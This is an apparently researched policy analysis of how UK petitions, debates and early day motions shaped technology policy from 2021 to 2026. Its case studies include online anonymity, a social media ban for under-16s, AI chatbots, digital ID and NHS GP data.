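Campaigners for technology spending would find the fuel duty case hard to copy. The tax rise was due on a set date, every driver would notice it, and Osborne could stop it within weeks by making an order. Campaigners for public computing power or more AI research usually have to compete for money in a spending review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years at once, and few voters would notice if they failed. Their position is more like that of the brain tumour research campaigners, who got money almost two years after the debate, much of it still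 unspent five years later.

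## Online harms: from petitions on abuse to limits for under-16s

New rules for technology companies cost the Treasury much less than research funds or public computing power, so petitioners who ask for rules may be more likely to succeed. One large campaign called for all social media users to verify their identity, and another called for children under 16 to be kept off social media. Ministers refused both at first, but later adopted a voluntary version of identity verification and nearly all of the under-16s proposal. MPs made a third demand, for limits on AI chatbots, in an early day motion.

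### Katie Price's petitions

The television personality Katie Price has a disabled son, Harvey, who has received a great deal of abuse online. Her first petition asked the government to make online abuse a specific criminal offence and to create a register of offenders. It had more than 220,000 signatures when the 2017 election closed it early. The Petitions Committee of the next Parliament took up the subject and reported in January 2019 that social media companies had failed to regulate themselves and that the law on online abuse was "not fit for purpose". The government replied that its forthcoming plans for online harms would help keep all users safe.

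The House of Commons Petitions Committee's next report on the subject, *Tackling Online Abuse* (2022), describes two more petitions from 2019, both started by Bobby Norris, a reality television performer who had received homophobic abuse. The first called for a specific offence of online homophobia and gathered more than 153,000 signatures. By the time MPs debated it that July, the government had said it would wait for the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, to finish two reviews. The second called for platforms and internet providers to block people who open new accounts after a ban. Ministers replied that the law should not require a particular technology that might soon be out of date. That petition had more than 133,000 signatures when another election closed it.

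In March 2021 Price started a petition for a law requiring verified ID to open a social media account, with children using a parent's. It collected 696,955 signatures, according to UK Parliament's *Make verified ID a requirement for opening a social media account*. More than 500,000 of them came in the weeks after the final of the European Championship that July, when England's Black players received racist abuse. The total is a poor guide to what the petition itself achieved, because the abuse was widely reported and ministers would have come under pressure to respond to it without any petition.

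By then the government had refused. It replied in May 2021 that compulsory verification "could disproportionately impact users who rely on anonymity to protect their identity". Its examples included whistleblowers, victims of abuse and young people exploring their sexuality, and it added that about 3.5 million people had no valid photo ID. This was the government's second reply, sent after the Petitions Committee asked for one that dealt more directly with what Price wanted.

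### An option instead of a requirement

A milder proposal, from the campaign group Clean Up The Internet, was also circulating in Westminster. The group wanted platforms to offer users a "right to verify" their identity and a right to block unverified accounts. Siobhan Baillie, a Conservative backbencher, put both ideas into a ten-minute rule bill, a type of private member's bill that an MP introduces with a short speech. The bill's full title, given on UK Parliament's page for the *Social Media Platforms (Identity Verification) Bill*, almost summarises what the government later did.

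| | Price's petition, 2021 | Baillie's bill, 2021–22 | Online Safety Act 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to verify their identity | Everyone opening an account | Nobody, but platforms must offer it | Nobody, but the largest services must offer it to adults |
| What happens to people who don't | They can't open an account | Other users can limit or block contact with them | Adult users can filter them out |
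| Children | Use a parent's ID | Same option as other users | No right to verify |

The Act is much closer to Baillie's bill than to the petition. Someone can still send abuse from an anonymous account, but the target can choose not to see it. When it announced the change, the government acknowledged in *New plans to protect people from anonymous trolls online* that the new duty would not stop people from posting abuse that was legal and within a platform's rules. Price's demand remains unmet, and Kilduff repeated it in a newer petition, *Require all social media platforms to verify identity of accounts*.

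Baillie also started before Price, opening a Westminster Hall debate on online anonymity on 13 January 2021, about seven weeks before the petition opened (Parallel Parliament, 2021). openDemocracy's *We can't put internet anonymity in the box* said the petition had triggered a further debate in the Chamber on 24 March. The petition may have helped to secure that debate, but MPs were already pressing the issue. MPs on both sides of the argument got little from the minister. The MP who closed the March debate said the minister had recognised the calls for verification but that the House "did not quite hear about the steps that could be taken" (Parallel Parliament's *Online Anonymity and Anonymous Abuse*, 2021).

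### Who changed the Online Safety Bill?

The government published a draft of the bill on 12 May 2021, a week after refusing Price's petition. Mishcon de Reya's *The Online Safety Bill* described the draft as silent on anonymity, although ministers later said its general duties already covered anonymous abuse. The draft gave users no right to verify their identity or to block people who hadn't. Existing plans therefore do not explain the duty well, and ministers must have changed their minds over the following nine months.

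On 1 December 2021, Chris Philp, the technology minister, told the Petitions Committee that ministers were already considering several proposals "very carefully". One was to let people choose whether to see posts from unverified accounts (House of Commons Petitions Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2021). Philp's Secretary of State, Nadine Dorries, had promised tougher laws against trolls in a *Daily Mail* article on 22 October. The murder of the Conservative MP Sir David Amess a week earlier had led colleagues to demand action on anonymous abuse.

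On 14 December a joint committee of MPs and peers, which Parliament had set up to examine the draft, published its report. Kinsella (2021), writing for Clean Up The Internet that day, was "delighted" to find the group's proposals among the recommendations. When the Commons debated the report on 13 January 2022, the official record listed Price's petition as a relevant document (Streetguide's *Draft Online Safety Bill Report* (2022)).

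The Petitions Committee published its own report on 1 February 2022 and in effect rejected the petitioner's call for compulsory ID. It had heard that the police can usually trace an anonymous account but lack the staff to do it often. Bertie Vidgen of the Alan Turing Institute told the committee that quantitative research had not firmly established a link between anonymity and abuse. In sessions the committee ran in 12 schools, some pupils thought compulsory ID would deter abuse, but others worried about identity theft or said they had no ID. The committee recommended that the largest platforms let users verify their identity and let them block people who chose not to verify theirs.

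This matches what the government did 24 days later, but the committee probably reported too late to be the main cause. Philp had warned in December that turning a recommendation into a clause was a "surprisingly long process", and that an earlier report would have more chance of influencing the bill. He was also considering the idea two months before the committee recommended it. The committee's hearings may have mattered more than its report, since Stephen Kinsella had argued for optional verification at one in November.

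Ministers announced the duty on Friday 25 February, and MPs debated the petitions by Price and Norris on Monday 28 February. The speeches can't have caused a decision already announced, but ministers knew the debate was coming and may have wanted something to offer. Philp used the announcement in his reply. The debate explains little beyond the choice of day, because the bill was only weeks from its introduction and ministers were announcing changes to it one at a time. A couple of weeks earlier, they had extended it to cover commercial pornography.

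Ministers credited different people on different occasions. In a written statement that Friday, *2022 Statement on Online Safety*, Philp (2022) thanked the joint committee, the Petitions Committee, another Commons committee and campaigners. In its formal reply to the joint committee, the UK government said the duty addressed a concern raised by that committee and many others. In the debate on Monday, Philp said the government had acted "in response to the campaign" by Baillie and other MPs (transcript in Parallel Parliament, 2022). The press release mentioned the abuse of England's footballers but not the petition.

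Philp's tribute to Baillie is better evidence of influence than the other thanks because her bill contained the same two measures, although he also had a reason to praise a colleague in his own party. Most likely, Baillie and Clean Up The Internet supplied the idea, and the scrutiny of the draft bill gave ministers a convenient time to adopt it. The petition kept attention on the subject, but so did the footballers and the death of Amess. The government could plausibly have adopted the same duty without Price's petition, but it seems much less likely to have done so if it had not been rewriting a bill.

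Kinsella told the MPs examining the bill in May 2022 that "we are happy with the approach", and that focusing on anonymity had always been the wrong place to start (Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2022)). Price's petition, which 696,955 people signed, had aimed to remove anonymity. The duty could be counted as a partial success for her petition, but it gave Kinsella's group, which had a different aim, nearly everything it had asked for.

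### A minimum age of 16

In November 2024 Kim Campbell started a petition to stop social media companies letting children under 16 create accounts. It closed with 132,102 signatures, according to UK Parliament's *Introduce 16 as the minimum age for children to have social media* (2024). The government's first reply described the Online Safety Act at length without saying whether ministers would support a ban. After the Petitions Committee asked for a more direct answer, the government said it was "not currently minded to support a ban" because the evidence of harm was mixed and parents had a right to make decisions about their children's upbringing.

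MPs debated the petition on 24 February 2025 (transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Westminster Hall*, 2025). Many speakers wanted tighter limits but disagreed about which ones. Tony Vaughan, who opened the debate for the Petitions Committee, reported that the children's charity NSPCC opposed an outright ban because it might push children towards less regulated sites. Josh MacAlister, a Labour backbencher who had been talking to the regulator, Ofcom, made the most useful contribution. He told the minister, Chris Bryant, that the Act had two gaps. Platforms did not have to set a minimum age, and Ofcom could regulate how a platform worked only in relation to harmful content, so it could do little about a feed that kept a child scrolling through harmless videos for hours.

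Bryant conceded that the law was not good enough in "four or five different areas". He said he couldn't make commitments for the government but would be "absolutely amazed" if it did not legislate again within a few years. He also said "nothing is off the table". This sounds more open to change than the written reply of December, but he was repeating his Secretary of State's position, so it can't be attributed to the debate. Bryant still wanted to bring the existing Act fully into force before adding to it. He also questioned how much of the decline in children's mental health was due to social media, and suggested the pandemic and brain injuries had played a part. Damian Hinds, a former Education Secretary, objected that the decline had begun before the pandemic and had happened in other countries too.

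MacAlister's private member's bill originally aimed to raise from 13 to 16 the age at which children can agree to companies using their data, which would have made it harder for platforms to tailor feeds to younger teenagers. By the time the Commons considered it on 7 March, he had reduced it to a request for official advice, research and a decision within a year, hoping to win government support. The bill did not become law.

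Ministers made no further commitment until 20 January 2026, when the government announced that it would consult on a ban for under-16s. By then, Australia's ban for under-16s had taken effect, in December 2025, and more than 60 Labour MPs had written to the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, asking him to follow. In the House of Lords, the Conservative peer Lord Nash had proposed adding a ban to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill. Peers voted for his amendment by 261 to 150 the day after the government's announcement.

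| Date | Ministers' position on a ban | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2024 | No direct answer | The petition had qualified for a reply |
| 17 December 2024 | "not currently minded to support a ban" | The Petitions Committee had asked for a clearer reply |
| 24 February 2025 | "nothing is off the table" | MPs had debated the petition |
| 20 January 2026 | Would consult on one | Labour MPs had written to Starmer, and the Lords were about to vote |
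| Reply to a later petition, after 2 March 2026 | "still no consensus on how" to act | The Lords had voted for a ban and the consultation had opened |
| 15 June 2026 | Would introduce one | Ministers had consulted the public |
| 8 December 2026 | Laid regulations to start it on 26 May 2027 | A new Prime Minister had taken over |

Of the government's changes of position, its decision in January 2026 to hold a consultation looks most like a response to Parliament. The timing is consistent with ministers reacting in advance to the vote in the Lords. The government still lost that vote, but the consultation gave ministers a reason to ask MPs not to write a ban on under-16s using social media into the bill. Ministers asked instead for a power to set limits by regulation, which would let them act after the consultation without another Act. In late March, the Hansard Society still listed under-16s'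 access to social media among the Lords amendments that had put ministers under "intense pressure".

The Lords deserve only part of the credit, since peers were responding to many of the same things as ministers. Australia had shown that a government could pass a ban and bring it into force, which weakened the argument that nobody could enforce one. The letter from Labour MPs also mattered, because a government with a large majority can reverse a Lords defeat only if its own MPs vote with it. After the consultation, ministers could still have settled for curfews or limits on addictive features instead of a ban.

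The science department (DSIT) announced the ban in *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026). In July, ministers proposed default curfews for 16- and 17-year-olds, according to *UK embraces social media curfews for teenagers* (Shehadi, 2026). Andy Burnham then replaced Starmer as Prime Minister and kept the policy. According to DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026), the government expects the age limit to cover YouTube, X, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and several other platforms, which will have to use "highly-effective age checks". Messaging apps and educational services will stay open to children. Ofcom is to publish the full list in May.

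Campbell therefore got almost exactly what she had asked for, about two years after her petition opened. The government decided to introduce a ban nearly 16 months after the debate, and nothing Bryant said in February 2025 committed it to one. The best evidence that the debate mattered is that the new rules address the two gaps MacAlister described to Bryant. They impose a minimum age, and they apply to platforms with endless feeds or other features that keep users engaged, whether or not the content is harmful. But MacAlister had also raised these gaps with Ofcom and was promoting a bill on a related problem, so officials probably knew about them already.

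### AI chatbots

MPs concerned about AI chatbots began with an early day motion, the weakest tool available to them, which they tabled on 3 February 2026 (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence chatbots*, 2026). They complained that chatbots encourage emotional attachment without having to tell users repeatedly that they are not talking to a human, and that some pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers. They called on the government to restrict chatbots according to the risk of mental harm, so that children could use only those that were safe and suitable for their age.

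Thirty-nine MPs signed, including six sponsors. Of the other 33 MPs, 22 were Liberal Democrats and only one, Rachael Maskell, was Labour. A minister would have seen little sign of discontent among the government's own MPs.

Less than two weeks later, the government said it would make all chatbot providers comply with the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content. Some chatbots had escaped those rules because Parliament wrote the Act mainly for search engines and for services where users share material with one another. The motion came first, so it could have prompted the promise, but the events of January are a much more likely cause. People had used Grok, the chatbot on X, to make sexualised images of real women and children, and Ofcom had opened an investigation. The promise also dealt with a different problem from the motion, because a chatbot can make a lonely teenager dependent on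 it, or give bad advice as a pretend therapist, without producing anything illegal.

Ministers planned to close the gap through the Crime and Policing Bill, which had reached the Lords. The Hansard Society said in March that amendments on AI to this bill showed the dangers of rushed law-making and of giving ministers too much power. It also said Lords amendments might force concessions on AI safety, among other subjects. Since the two Houses normally have to agree on a bill's wording, ministers had to accept, replace or defeat whatever peers added, but they could leave the early day motion unanswered indefinitely. New legal duties on chatbots are therefore much more likely to have come from the bill and the reaction to Grok than from the motion.

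### Debates held while a bill is open

A debate may count for more when ministers have a relevant bill that they can still change. A minister who likes an idea can then add a clause, rather than having to persuade colleagues to make room for new legislation, which may be years away. The debates on anonymity fit this explanation. No bill had been published when they took place in January and March 2021, and soon afterwards the government refused compulsory verification without offering anything like Baillie's alternative. It adopted her idea in February 2022, when officials were rewriting the draft bill.

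The draft stage may be the best time to win changes to a bill, because a minister can present them as the result of listening, while giving way after the bill is introduced may look weak. Philp told the petitions debate in February 2022 that the government had been in "very careful listening mode" since it published the draft, and that the bill would be very different as a result.

An open bill isn't enough to change policy, though. When MPs debated Campbell's petition in February 2025, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill was already before Parliament, and the Conservatives had recently lost a vote on using it to ban smartphones in schools. Eleven months later, while the same bill was in the Lords, ministers promised a consultation on a ban. They now faced peers they could not outvote and dozens of Labour MPs who agreed with those peers. This fits what Russell and Gover found about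 Lords defeats.

The pattern could also overstate the effect of debates and petitions. Governments introduce bills on subjects where they have already decided to act, so ministers are more likely to accept suggestions about them whether or not MPs hold a debate. By early 2022 ministers wanted a tougher Online Safety Bill and had agreed to several changes. They might have added optional verification even if nobody had petitioned or asked for a debate.

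A fairer test would compare proposals for changing the same bill, such as the recommendations in the joint committee's report on the draft Online Safety Bill. A researcher could separate the recommendations that MPs had pressed in backbench or petition debates from those that appeared only in the report and in written evidence, then check which ones the government adopted. Ministers' general attitude to the bill would be the same for both groups, but the researcher would still have to allow for how popular and costly each recommendation was.

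Opponents of the age limit had to make their case when there was no longer a bill to amend. Their petition collected 217,682 signatures, some 85,000 more than Campbell's, and the UK Parliament petitions site listed its debate for 2 November 2026. By then, ministers had announced the ban and planned to introduce it through regulations, which Parliament can accept or reject but cannot normally amend. The government laid the regulations five weeks after the listed debate date. An MP who wanted to exempt 15-year-olds or leave YouTube off the list could ask the minister to rewrite the rules but could not put new wording to a vote.

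## Petitions to stop a technology policy: digital ID, online safety and video games

Opponents of the under-16s age limit got their debate after ministers had already decided on the limit. The petition against digital ID, a scheme for people to prove their identity with a phone app, apparently predates Keir Starmer's announcement of the scheme in September 2025, as it refers only to "reports that this is being looked at". Nearly three million people signed it, and by the following July the government had abandoned the plan. MPs debated two other large technology petitions in the same six weeks as the digital ID petition, and ministers granted neither.

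| | Digital ID | Online Safety Act | Video games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Commit to not introducing digital ID cards | Repeal the Act | Stop publishers disabling games they have sold unless buyers can keep or repair them |
| Signatures | 2,984,193 | 550,137 | 189,887 |
| Written reply | 2 October 2025: "We will introduce a digital ID" | 28 July 2025: "no plans to repeal" it | 3 February 2025: "no plans to amend" consumer law |
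| Debate | 8 December 2025 | 15 December 2025 | 3 November 2025 |
| Position in early December 2026 | Scheme abandoned | Act in force, with tighter rules on the way | No known change in the law |

### What ministers dropped in January 2026

In its reply to the UK Parliament petition *Do not introduce Digital ID cards*, the government said that nobody would have to obtain a digital ID but that it would be "mandatory for some applications", mainly starting a job. Employers must already check that new recruits have the right to work in the UK, often by looking at a passport. The plan would have required them to check the new digital ID instead by the end of the Parliament.

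So many MPs came to the debate that some had to stand. Josh Simons, the Cabinet Office minister who replied, conceded nothing. He promised a consultation and a bill, listed what he called myths about the scheme, and refused to let other MPs interrupt him. But the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Digital ID Debate* (2025) shows that he talked mostly about making public services easier to use. He never defended the requirement for workers or mentioned illegal migration, which the government's reply in October had put first. Ministers may already have had doubts about compulsion, or Simons may have preferred the easier argument.

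Five weeks later the government dropped the requirement. On 15 January 2026 the Conservative Mike Wood asked an urgent question about the change, and Simons had to explain the new policy (transcript in Westminster Brief's *Digital ID*, 2026).

| | Plan in October 2025 | Plan after January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Having a government digital ID | Optional, but necessary for a new job | Optional for everyone |
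| Right-to-work checks | Employers must check the government's digital ID | Employers must check digitally, but can accept a passport or a private ID service |
| Public services | Some uses mandatory | Nobody will need a digital ID to use them |
| The scheme itself | Free to everyone eligible by the end of the Parliament | The same |

This met only part of the petitioners' demand, because they opposed "the creation of any national ID system" and the government still planned to build one. One MP asked whether compulsory digital checks would bring in compulsory ID "by the back door". Someone with a passport would not need the government's ID, since an employer could scan the passport. It was less clear whether people without a passport would need the ID, and ministers left that question to the consultation.

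### Why ministers gave up compulsion

Ministers do not seem to have named the petition as a reason. None of the 38 people who spoke on 15 January mentioned it. It did not come up on 3 March either, when the Home Affairs Committee questioned Darren Jones, the Cabinet minister in charge of the scheme, and Mike Tapp, the migration minister, even though Robbie Moore, who had opened the petition debate, was one of the MPs asking questions. This is only weak evidence that the petition didn't matter, because ministers are reluctant to admit giving in to pressure.

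The transcript of the Home Affairs Committee's *New digital forms of ID* (2026) contains other reasons. One was that people in Northern Ireland can choose to be British, Irish or both, and a compulsory ID from the UK government would have been awkward for those who consider themselves Irish. The Liberal Democrat Paul Kohler asked Tapp whether the Home Office had warned that compulsion would conflict with the common travel area, which lets British and Irish citizens live and work in each other's countries. After Kohler had pressed him several times, Tapp agreed that "It was a concern that was raised in meetings". Companies that sell identity checks had also complained that a compulsory government ID would damage their businesses, and Jones had assured them that he did not want that.

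These are good reasons not to make digital ID compulsory, but both already applied on the day Starmer announced the scheme. Tapp told the committee that the Home Office had been involved "from the first meeting to the last". Ministers may have needed until January to work through the problems, as Tapp said, or they may have hoped to find a way round them until the opposition made that effort not worthwhile.

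Some of that opposition came from Labour's own MPs. In the petition debate, Rachael Maskell said she had looked for evidence that ID cards prevent illegal working and found none, and Melanie Onn asked whether the scheme was good value for money. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, doubted that the government's cyber-security was good enough for compulsory ID. In January, a Labour MP who had spoken against compulsion thanked Simons for "his engagement over recent months", which suggests that ministers had been talking to critics in their own party well before the announcement.

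Ministers had reason to listen, because the scheme needed an Act of Parliament. Labour had a large majority, but its 2024 manifesto hadn't mentioned ID cards. By convention, the House of Lords does not block bills that carry out manifesto promises, so peers would have been freer to oppose this one. Dropping compulsion is therefore a plausible case of an anticipated reaction, in which ministers gave up the most unpopular part of a bill before publishing it.

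The petition could have contributed by showing MPs how many of their own constituents objected. In the debate, MPs from several parties quoted their local totals. Wendy Morton, a Conservative, called the 4,400 signatures from her constituency "unheard-of", but the average across the 650 constituencies was about 4,600. Opposition therefore extended beyond a few constituencies, and Labour MPs could see it in their own seats. Onn, for example, had more than 6,500 signatures in Great Grimsby and Cleethorpes.

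MPs had other ways to learn that the public opposed digital ID. Damian Hinds had received hundreds of emails after starting his own petition. Labour MP Jo Platt had held a public meeting where people overwhelmingly opposed making digital ID compulsory. Polls measured national opinion better than the petition because they also included people who supported the policy. The research group More in Common found that support for digital ID fell sharply after Starmer announced the scheme. Without the petition, ministers would still have known that the public had turned against digital ID, though individual MPs might have felt less pressure.

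The debate itself probably added little. MPs had already discussed compulsory ID in Westminster Hall on 21 October (Westminster Brief's *Mandatory Digital ID*, 2025). Thirteen campaign groups sent MPs a joint briefing for the December debate (Statewatch's *Joint briefing on the “do not introduce digital ID cards” parliamentary petition*, 2025), but they had also been making their case elsewhere. When an MP raised the petition on 17 December, nine days after the debate, another minister, Ian Murray, said he was sure the Petitions Committee would schedule a debate "in due course" (Westminster Brief's *Digital ID System*).

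Cost is a less convincing explanation for the January change. The Office for Budget Responsibility had put the cost of the scheme at £1.8 billion, and ministers rejected that figure without offering their own. Making the ID voluntary would not obviously save much, since the government still had to build a system that everyone could use. The change might have weakened the financial case. Labour's Gareth Snell asked how many people would have to sign up before the promised savings appeared, and Simons had no figure.

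### A new prime minister cancels the rest

In March, the government still seemed committed to a voluntary scheme. A member of the Home Affairs Committee asked Jones whether the government might require digital checks without providing its own ID, and Jones said no. Two weeks later, in its response to Parallel Parliament's *Protect the Right to Live Without a Digital ID*, the government promised to put the voluntary principle into law.

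Labour then changed its leader. On 18 July, two days before Andy Burnham became Prime Minister, his spokesperson said he would scrap the scheme, according to Reuters' *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme* (2026). The stated reason was that the time and resources should go "where it's most needed, such as helping with the cost of living" (AFP's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026)). Employers would still have to check people's right to work.

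The petitioners had now won everything they asked for, but the petition had closed months before, and the change of leader explains the timing much better than the petition does. Burnham needed to show that his government would differ from Starmer's, and digital ID was an unpopular policy closely associated with Starmer. The petition may have contributed slightly and indirectly to the decision by helping to make the policy unpopular.

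Burnham could also abandon the scheme cheaply, because the government had not begun to build the system. Jones had told MPs in March that it was spending money only on staff, the consultation and drafting the bill. The new government said it would put the savings towards a tax cut on electricity bills, but SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026) mentions doubts about whether the £1.8 billion had ever been fully allocated.

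### Repealing the Online Safety Act

Half a million people signed a petition to repeal the Online Safety Act, which was already in force. The petition's creator was worried about small hobby forums. According to UK Parliament's *Repeal the Online Safety Act*, volunteers who ran sites about trains, football or hamsters were closing them because they lacked the resources to comply. Many signatories were probably objecting to age checks instead, because the petition grew suddenly in July 2025, when websites had to start checking users' ages before showing them pornography and other material harmful to children.

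The government replied on 28 July, three days after those checks became compulsory, and dealt mainly with the hobby forums. It said that low-risk sites needed only a few basic measures, such as clear terms of service, a way for users to complain and a named contact for Ofcom. Ofcom had written to the Secretary of State on 8 July, promising to be sensible with small, low-risk sites. The debate took place five months later, so it can't have caused that promise.

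Ministers refused to exempt small sites from the Online Safety Act because some of the most dangerous sites are small, including forums that encourage suicide. They thought a general exemption would defeat one of the Act's purposes. They later compromised on digital ID, where they could give up compulsion and still have the digital checks they wanted.

By the time MPs debated the petition on 15 December 2025, ministers were under more pressure to tighten the rules than to repeal them. A year later, the Act was still in force and the government was adding the age limit for under-16s.

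### Games that stop working

Supporters of the video games petition wanted ministers to make a new rule rather than drop one. The petition was part of Stop Killing Games, a campaign that the YouTuber Ross Scott started in 2024. Some games work only while connected to the publisher's servers, so buyers can no longer play them once the publisher switches the servers off. The campaigners wanted a legal right to keep or repair such games.

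The government refused on 3 February 2025 (DLA Piper, *UK Government confirms it will not amend consumer law*), before the petition had reached 100,000 signatures. It replied that no law required companies to support old software and that servers with few players can be expensive to run (UK Parliament, *Prohibit publishers irrevocably disabling video games they have already sold*). It added that existing consumer law might require a publisher to keep a game playable, for example offline, if the publisher had led buyers to believe that they could play it indefinitely. But a publisher could avoid that duty by warning buyers that the game might stop working, which would not give the campaigners what they wanted.

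The government might not have needed a new Act to go further. As the reply also noted, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets ministers add to the list of commercial practices that are always unfair, if they consult first and both Houses approve. Switching off a game may not fit on that list. Still, a shortage of time for new bills can't be the whole reason for the refusal.

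The petition and the debate made no visible difference to the government's position. In a written answer that July, after the petition had closed, Chris Bryant repeated that there were "no plans". Craig reports in *UK Parliament debates Stop Killing Games campaign, but government maintains current stance* that dozens of MPs argued for the campaign in Westminster Hall in November. The government again said that existing law was adequate.

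British players may yet get what they petitioned for through a European Union rule, without any decision by their own government. Video Games Chronicle's *'Digital ownership must be respected'* reports that more than a million people signed a similar petition in Europe. The industry's lobbyists there say that keeping games playable would be legally risky and far too expensive. But if the EU did adopt a rule, publishers might find it easier to keep games working in Britain too.

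### Why only one petition got its way

The digital ID petition was the largest of the three, the only one against a policy that had not become law, and the only one on which Labour was openly divided. The scheme was also cheap to abandon and had few organised defenders. Because all five factors would have helped the digital ID petition, three cases are not enough to tell which mattered most, or whether the scheme would have survived without one of them. The cases do count against some of the simpler explanations.

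The number of signatures alone doesn't decide whether a petition succeeds. The Online Safety Act petition had nearly three times as many signatures as the one on video games and did no better. Moore told MPs that the only recent petitions comparable with his in size had called for a general election, and they did not produce one. In early November, Jamie Stone told the Hansard Society that the digital ID petition was "just about to hit 3 million signatures". It gained hardly any more after that, yet ministers defended compulsion for another two months. Signatures may take time to influence ministers through MPs, but something besides the total must have changed.

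Objecting before a policy becomes law probably helps. Jones described digital ID in March as "an idea at this stage as opposed to a thing", whereas companies had already spent money on complying with the Online Safety Act and Ofcom was enforcing it. Opponents of digital ID were also in effect defending the status quo, and petitioners who did that had an advantage in the study of petitions from 2017 to 2019. Their success was still unusual, because petitions in that study almost never overcame a hostile reply on a subject missing from the manifesto.

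Divisions in the governing party plausibly explain the January change. Ministers would soon have needed Labour MPs to vote for a digital ID bill, and many of those MPs disliked compulsory ID. Leaving consumer law unchanged required no vote, so the MPs who spoke up for video game players had nothing to bargain with. On online safety, Labour backbenchers were pushing for stricter rules.

The consequences of giving way are harder to compare. Ministers could drop compulsory ID and keep the digital checks, while repealing the Online Safety Act would have removed protections that parents and children's charities had spent years campaigning for. A new rule on video games would have cost the Treasury little but imposed costs on publishers, who had an obvious interest in opposing it. Compulsory ID had no comparable group behind it. Even the companies that sell digital identity checks opposed it, and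 Jones admitted that the government itself had left "a period of silence" after announcing the scheme.

A better comparison would be with other policies that Starmer's government announced and then dropped. On 15 January a Liberal Democrat MP called digital ID the government's 13th U-turn. If ministers had retreated just as readily on subjects with no large petition, that would suggest pressure from Labour MPs and the polls was enough by itself.

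## Data protection, facial recognition and the Horizon computer system

MPs who raise medical databases, police cameras or the rules of evidence can seldom quote thousands of signatures from their own constituencies, as MPs who opposed digital ID could. They usually have the support of a few interested colleagues and some experts, and ministers lose few votes by ignoring them. When ministers did change policy on these subjects, someone outside the Commons had usually made the old policy hard to continue.

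### Copying patients' GP records

General practitioners (GPs), the family doctors of the National Health Service (NHS), hold the fullest record of most people's health. NHS bodies in England have twice tried to copy these records into a central database for planning and research. No backbench debate clearly changed the outcome of either attempt. Both times, the NHS had postponed the collection before MPs debated it.

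The first scheme, care.data, was due to start in spring 2014. Doctors' organisations and privacy campaigners complained that many households had never seen the leaflet explaining how to opt out, and NHS England postponed the scheme on 18 February. MPs had their best chance to shape it in March, when the Care Bill returned to the Commons. Ministers added a clause that allowed the release of patient data only for purposes such as providing care or promoting health, at least partly in response to recent press reports that actuaries advising insurers had obtained hospital records. More than a million people objected to the sharing of their records, and the government closed care.data in July 2016 after a review by Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian.

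In May 2021 NHS Digital, the health service's data agency, tried again. It gave patients six weeks to opt out, until 23 June, and planned to start collecting on 1 July. The British Medical Association (BMA), which is the doctors' union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) called for a pause. In a briefing for MPs, BMA and RCGP (2021) complained that NHS Digital had publicised the plan only on its own online platforms and left GPs to explain it to everyone else.

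On 8 June the health minister Jo Churchill told the Commons that the start would move to 1 September. Computing's *Government to delay controversial NHS data sharing plan* reported her saying that ministers had "conversed with stakeholders over the past couple of days". In a letter, the doctors' bodies, the BMA and RCGP (2021), attributed the delay to their "extensive joint lobbying". Armstrong (2021), in *GP data scheme may face further delay*, wrote that it followed a legal challenge. Practice Index's *U turn after protests over practice data* reported that privacy campaigners had threatened the challenge with the support of the Doctors' Association. These accounts are compatible, since the lawyers and the doctors were asking for the same thing.

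Parliament may have influenced the choice of day. Baroness Cumberlege, a Conservative peer, had tabled a question for that Tuesday about patient consent and sharing data with outside organisations (Parallel Parliament, 2021), so a minister had to defend the plan or announce something better. This is a weak form of influence, because the pressure to delay had built up elsewhere.

The Conservative backbencher David Davis got an adjournment debate on 24 June, 16 days after the postponement. In *2021 Speech on the Use of Patient Data*, Davis (2021) objected to opening some 55 million medical records to drug companies. He complained that ministers planned "to collect the data first and think about the problems second" (quoted from Parallel Parliament). On 23 June, Labour's Dawn Butler had tabled an early day motion calling on the government to stop the plan immediately. It received 28 signatures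 (UK Parliament, 2021).

Davis's debate can't explain the June delay, but it may have helped to win a firmer promise about security. Doctors wanted researchers to use the records only inside a "trusted research environment", a secure system where they can analyse data without taking copies away. Churchill had said on 8 June that the NHS would build one. In their briefing for the debate, the doctors' bodies still wanted a clear public commitment that researchers would have no other means of access. Matt Hancock, the Health Secretary, answered Davis himself and seems to have given that commitment. In *Available next steps (in early July 2021) for implementing the despatch box* (2021), the privacy group medConfidential interpreted his answer as an announcement that the programme would use only the secure environment.

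Hancock resigned two days after the debate, but Churchill repeated the promise on 19 July, writing to every GP in England that researchers would get access only through the secure environment. Digital Health reported that she also dropped the September deadline for opting out and promised that patients who opted out later could have their data deleted. The doctors had also asked for that right to deletion. She set no new start date and made the collection conditional on three tests, according to Pulse Today's *Government further postpones GP data collection scheme after backlash*.

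In a statement that day, the doctors' bodies RCGP and BMA (2021) said they had been "closely involved in discussions" about what had to happen before any collection. Patients were also opting out. In early July medConfidential wrote of hundreds of thousands of opt-outs in June, and official figures later put the month's total above a million. Some GPs said they would refuse to hand over any data, and Armstrong found that NHS Digital had quietly withdrawn the formal notice telling practices to provide it.

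Doctors and patients could damage the scheme by not taking part, since a research database missing millions of patients is much less useful. Davis could make no comparable threat. Hancock used the debate to state the promise on security in public, but the negotiations and the opt-outs gave him much stronger reasons to make it. According to medConfidential (2021), the collection was still on hold at the end of the year, pending a working secure environment.

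### Police cameras that recognise faces

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of people the police are looking for. The Metropolitan Police first used it in August 2016. MPs held their first debate devoted to it more than eight years later, on 13 November 2024 (Computer Weekly, *MPs hold first ever debate on live facial recognition*, 2024). They had touched on facial recognition before, for example in the committee on the Criminal Justice Bill in January 2024. Chris Philp, then a minister, later wrote to the Labour MP Jess Phillips about whether police could use it to identify witnesses (Philp (2024), in *Criminal Justice Bill*).

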